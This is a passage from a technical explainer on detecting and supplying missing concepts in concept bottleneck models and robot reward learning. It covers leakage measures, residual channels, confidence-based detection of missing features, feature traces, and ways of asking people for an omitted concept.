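The model that uses only named concepts is about as accurate as the ordinary network when the concept set is complete, but falls 16 points behind on birds and 24 on animals when the set is incomplete. (The ordinary network's accuracy on birds also differs by four points between the two settings, even though it doesn't use concepts, so small differences mean little.) A simple score for completeness is the concept model's accuracy above chance divided by the ordinary network's. Guessing among 50 animals gives about 2%, so the nine concepts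 score (68.4 − 2)/(92.5 − 2), or about 0.73.

The row for true concept values helps to explain the gaps. For animals, even the true values of the nine concepts give only 76.2%, so the list lacks something that the network uses. For birds, the true values of the 22 concepts give 84.9%, far above the network, so much of that gap could come from the model's errors in scoring the concepts. A developer with a list of candidate concepts can make the same check by asking the person which ones apply to a few of the pictures and comparing the answers with the model's scores.

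### When a named concept carries unnamed information

The gap can also close for a bad reason. Leakage occurs when a model's score for a concept contains information about the label that the concept itself doesn't. If $\hat C_i$ is the model's representation of concept $i$ and $C_i$ its true value, the condition is

$$I(\hat C_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y).$$

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* illustrates this with a model that classifies celebrities as male or female. Its score for "young" also responds to the name of a basketball team in the picture, which helps the model predict "male". The paper proposes the following measure.

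1. Sort the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first.
2. Train two linear classifiers on the weakest concept, then on the weakest two, and so on. One classifier uses the true values and the other uses the model's scores.
3. Average the amounts by which the scores beat the true values, and scale the result so that its maximum is 1.

On the celebrity faces, a standard bottleneck trained on expert labels had a leakage of 0.41. Four models whose concept labels came from pretrained vision-language models had leakages from 0.42 to 0.99, although all four predicted the final label almost perfectly. On synthetic shapes, one such model scored 0.96 on the final label but only 0.31 on ranking images by each concept. The model trained on expert labels scored 0.99 on that ranking. Good final accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the named concepts.

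A long list makes the problem worse. The same study got lower accuracy on the birds than the developers of these models had reported, and attributed the difference to the length of the original lists, which had up to ten thousand concepts written by language models. Simple algebra supports this for scores by embedding similarity. If $u$ is the image embedding and $v_k$ the embedding of phrase $k$, a weighted sum of scores is

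$$\sum_k a_k\,(u\cdot v_k)=u\cdot\Big(\sum_k a_k v_k\Big).$$

With 512 independent phrases and embeddings of 512 numbers, the sum on the right can be any direction, so the "named" classifier can match the unrestricted one exactly, even if the phrases are random words. The test for a missing concept should therefore compare the classifier with single candidates or combinations of very few.

Researchers have not settled on a way to measure leakage. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that their measure depends on the kind of classifier used to estimate it, and they validated it mainly on synthetic data. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports that one of four designs had almost no leakage, but only because it predicts the label from the image and bypasses the concepts. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks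 and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, compare ten designs and credit four with preventing leakage.

One cause is the training method. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), the standard method trains the model to predict each concept from its representation, which makes the representation contain the concept but doesn't stop it from containing other things. The paper proposes also training the model to predict the representation from the concept, which penalises anything extra. A developer who can't retrain the scorer can still mask the part of the image that shows a concept and check whether the score drops. Sinha and Zhang describe earlier work by Raman and colleagues, who did this and found that models went on predicting the concept. If the score for "contains a mug" stays high after the developer covers the mug, the scorer is relying on something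 else.

### A channel for what the names miss

The usual remedy for an incomplete set of concepts is a residual, an extra channel that passes unnamed information from the image to the final prediction. In the table, a residual of 20 unnamed variables raised accuracy by 19 points on the incomplete bird set and 23 points on the incomplete animal set, but by less than a point on the complete sets. A large gain from a residual is a fairly good sign that the named concepts, as the model scores them, leave something out.

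The residual can also take over. If most of the prediction runs through the unnamed channel, correcting a named concept changes little. When Marcou and colleagues increased the residual to 500 variables, corrections left accuracy almost unchanged. They prevented this with an additional training term that penalises wrong predictions made after all the named concepts have been set to their true values. Their model also updates the residual when a person corrects a concept, using the dependencies it has learned:

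$$\mu_r+\Sigma_{rc}\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\,(z_c-\mu_c).$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_c$ are the predicted averages of the residual variables and the concept scores, $z_c$ holds the corrected scores, and the $\Sigma$ terms describe how the residual variables and scores vary together. If a residual variable usually rises by half a unit when the score for "stripes" rises by one, raising "stripes" by two raises the variable by one. With these additions, accuracy on the bird dataset with incomplete concepts passed 90% once a person had corrected all 22 concepts. Marcou and colleagues acknowledge that the update does little if the model learns only weak dependencies between the residual variables and the concepts.

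Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage* argues for residuals in general. A bottleneck with 22 named bird concepts and 500 unnamed variables reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for one without leakage, and predicted the named concepts about as well. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted variables for each species, about as many as two training runs of the leak-free model shared. The paper argues that an accurate model with a partial explanation is better than an inaccurate one whose explanation is no more complete. It acknowledges that leakage can encourage shortcuts, but sets the problem aside because shortcuts affect all neural networks.

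That exception is the main problem for guessing what a person meant. A residual trained on the rebuilt tank photographs would learn brightness as readily as tanks, and nobody could tell by inspecting it which one it had learned. The residual can show that something is missing, but it doesn't supply a concept that the person can confirm.

Removing the residual can lower a model's performance even when the model also has learned, unnamed concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model whose internal state is a sum of known concepts, unknown concepts (learned but unnamed) and a residual. Without the residual, the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, levelled off at about 0.31 instead of 0.36, and the developers kept the residual.

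### Low confidence as a sign of a missing feature

Roboticists have gone furthest in detecting a missing concept and then asking for it. In their setting, a person guides a robot arm that carries a cup, and the robot has a list of features that the person might care about, such as staying close to the table or away from a laptop. The intended concept is a set of weights $\theta$ on these features. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, model the probability that the person chooses a path $x$ as

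$$P(x\mid\theta,\beta)\propto e^{-\beta\,\theta\cdot\Phi(x)},$$

where $\Phi(x)$ lists how badly the path does on each feature. The number $\beta$ measures how consistently the person acts on the weights $\theta$. At zero, their choices look random. Earlier methods fixed $\beta$ in advance, so any input counted as evidence for one of the listed features. Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with the weights, and the robot asks for clarification if

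$$\arg\max_{\beta}\; b(\beta\mid\theta)<\beta_{\min}\quad\text{for every }\theta,$$

where $b$ is its belief after seeing the input. In words, it asks when the person looks erratic under every explanation on the list.

The rule also applies to yes/no labels, where the equivalent of $\beta$ is $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$ for a noise rate $\varepsilon$. In the desk example, brightness mislabels three of the first 20 photographs, so $\beta$ is about 1.7. After ten more photographs with random lighting, it has mislabeled about eight of 30, and $\beta$ falls to 1.0. A threshold of 1.4, which corresponds to one error in five, would accept brightness after 20 photographs and flag a possible missing concept after 30. Like the Bayesian catch-all, the rule works only if the person's input includes cases that the wrong candidate mislabels.

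Bobu and colleagues tested the rule on demonstrations by 12 people. When they avoided the laptop, which was on the robot's list, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weights. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, which wasn't on the list, confidence was low for every set of weights. The rule failed in two other cases.

- From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. The robot concluded with high confidence that the laptop mattered, just as the tank classifier settled on brightness.
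- Keeping the cup close to the table was on the list, but people lowered it gradually, whereas the robot's model expected it to go straight down. Single demonstrations therefore looked poorly explained although nothing was missing. All 12 together pointed to the right feature.

They also warn that a longer or more flexible list makes a missing feature harder to notice, because some entry will explain the input fairly well.

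For a push on the moving arm, the robot has to judge faster, so they derived a shortcut. If $u$ is the push and $u^*$ the smallest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount, then

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\|u\|^2-\|u^*\|^2)},$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push and $\lambda$ is a constant for the cost of effort. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes straight down, which wastes little effort, and $\hat\beta$ is high. Someone who twists the cup upright also happens to move it a little towards the table, but with far more effort than that movement needed, and $\hat\beta$ is low. In a study with 12 other participants, a robot that used this estimate ended closer to the desired behaviour than one with a fixed $\beta$ when the feature was missing from its list, and did equally well when the feature was present. Participants also reported less unintended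 learning, but didn't rate the robot's understanding of the task any higher. Ignoring a misunderstood correction prevents harm, but it doesn't teach the robot what the person wanted.

### Teaching the missing feature

Full demonstrations are a poor way to supply one missing feature, because each of them mixes that feature with all the others. Bobu and Tomlin (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, suggested asking for data about the missing feature alone. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, call these data feature traces. The person moves the arm from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from directly above the laptop to a comfortable distance away, and doesn't have to give any numbers. The robot assumes that a trace normally starts where the feature is strongest and that the feature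 decreases along the way, so a trace of 20 positions gives 190 pairs of positions ordered by feature strength. A neural network learns the feature from such pairs. The robot then adds it to its list of features and learns how much it matters.

With the new feature, the robot's estimate of what the person wanted carried over to new situations better than the estimate from a network trained directly on the raw positions. In a study with a simulated arm, non-experts could teach useful features. Results with novices' traces were less clear when people had to teach every feature from scratch.

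More recent work in this line has focused on features already on the list. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for features that vary widely across a person's demonstrations, since the person may not care about them or may not have attended to them. A language model first removes features irrelevant to the task. The robot then names the uncertain feature ("I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop") and asks for more demonstrations.

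In a test with 12 people, naming the feature improved the robot's behaviour by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range from the worst to the best path. Further demonstrations without guidance made it worse by 0.018, and demonstrations given after watching the robot's current behaviour made it worse by 0.016. The effects are small, and the explanation always named the right feature in this study. The robot also weighted the guided demonstrations differently, so the explanation may not account for the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that asking for more examples without saying what is unclear can fail to help. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) asks people to compare paths to settle the same kind of doubt. Both methods assume that someone has already supplied a list containing the right feature, so they can't replace the earlier test for a missing one.

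### What to ask the person for

Pooling suggestions from several models adds almost no work for the person, because the scoring step removes most of the extra suggestions. Of 60 phrases unrelated to the labels, an average of about 0.08 would pass by chance with three errors allowed. But pooling recovers only concepts that at least one model proposes, and the models in *HypoSpace* missed many of the same concepts. It also doesn't help when the scorer misjudges a concept.

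A "none of these" option takes one click, but people may accept a candidate that is close but wrong. Suppose 20% of lists lack the intended concept, half of the people given such a list settle for a near miss, and 5% of the people given a good list reject it by mistake. Then 10% of people end up with the wrong concept even with the option. Another 10% click "none of these" correctly and 4% click it by mistake, so 71% of those who click it (0.10/0.14) have an incomplete list. A click is therefore a reason to ask further, but not proof that the concept is missing.

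Showing pictures next to each candidate makes a near miss easier to notice. If lighting is unrelated to the mug's position in the wider collection, half of the photographs selected by "bright scene" are wrong, and four random ones would include a wrong one 94% of the time. If a "happy" score is wrong on 5% of the pictures it selects, four random ones would include a wrong one only 19% of the time.

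Asking the person to describe the concept in one typed sentence takes less time than collecting 44 more labels, and the sentence can name a concept that every model left out. It is probably best to ask before showing the list, so that the suggestions don't influence the wording. If the scorer's result for the sentence then contradicts the person's own labels, the fault probably lies in the scorer or the labels, not in the list. The system should therefore try another scorer, such as one that uses patch features, before it rejects the sentence or asks the person to reconsider. This method is of little use when someone recognises a concept but can't describe it.

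**Examples made for the purpose.** Feature traces suggest how such a person could teach a concept. They could photograph the mug in ten positions, from the far left of the laptop to the far right, keeping the lighting, the desk and the other objects the same so that only the mug's position can explain the order. The ten pictures would give 45 ordered pairs. No one has reported testing this with a candidate list. It requires control over the scene, which people who sort photographs of wild animals or old X-rays don't have. They would have to search their collection for pairs that differ in little else, or have an image model edit one picture, as Delisle and Perona did, and check that the edit changed the feature they meant.
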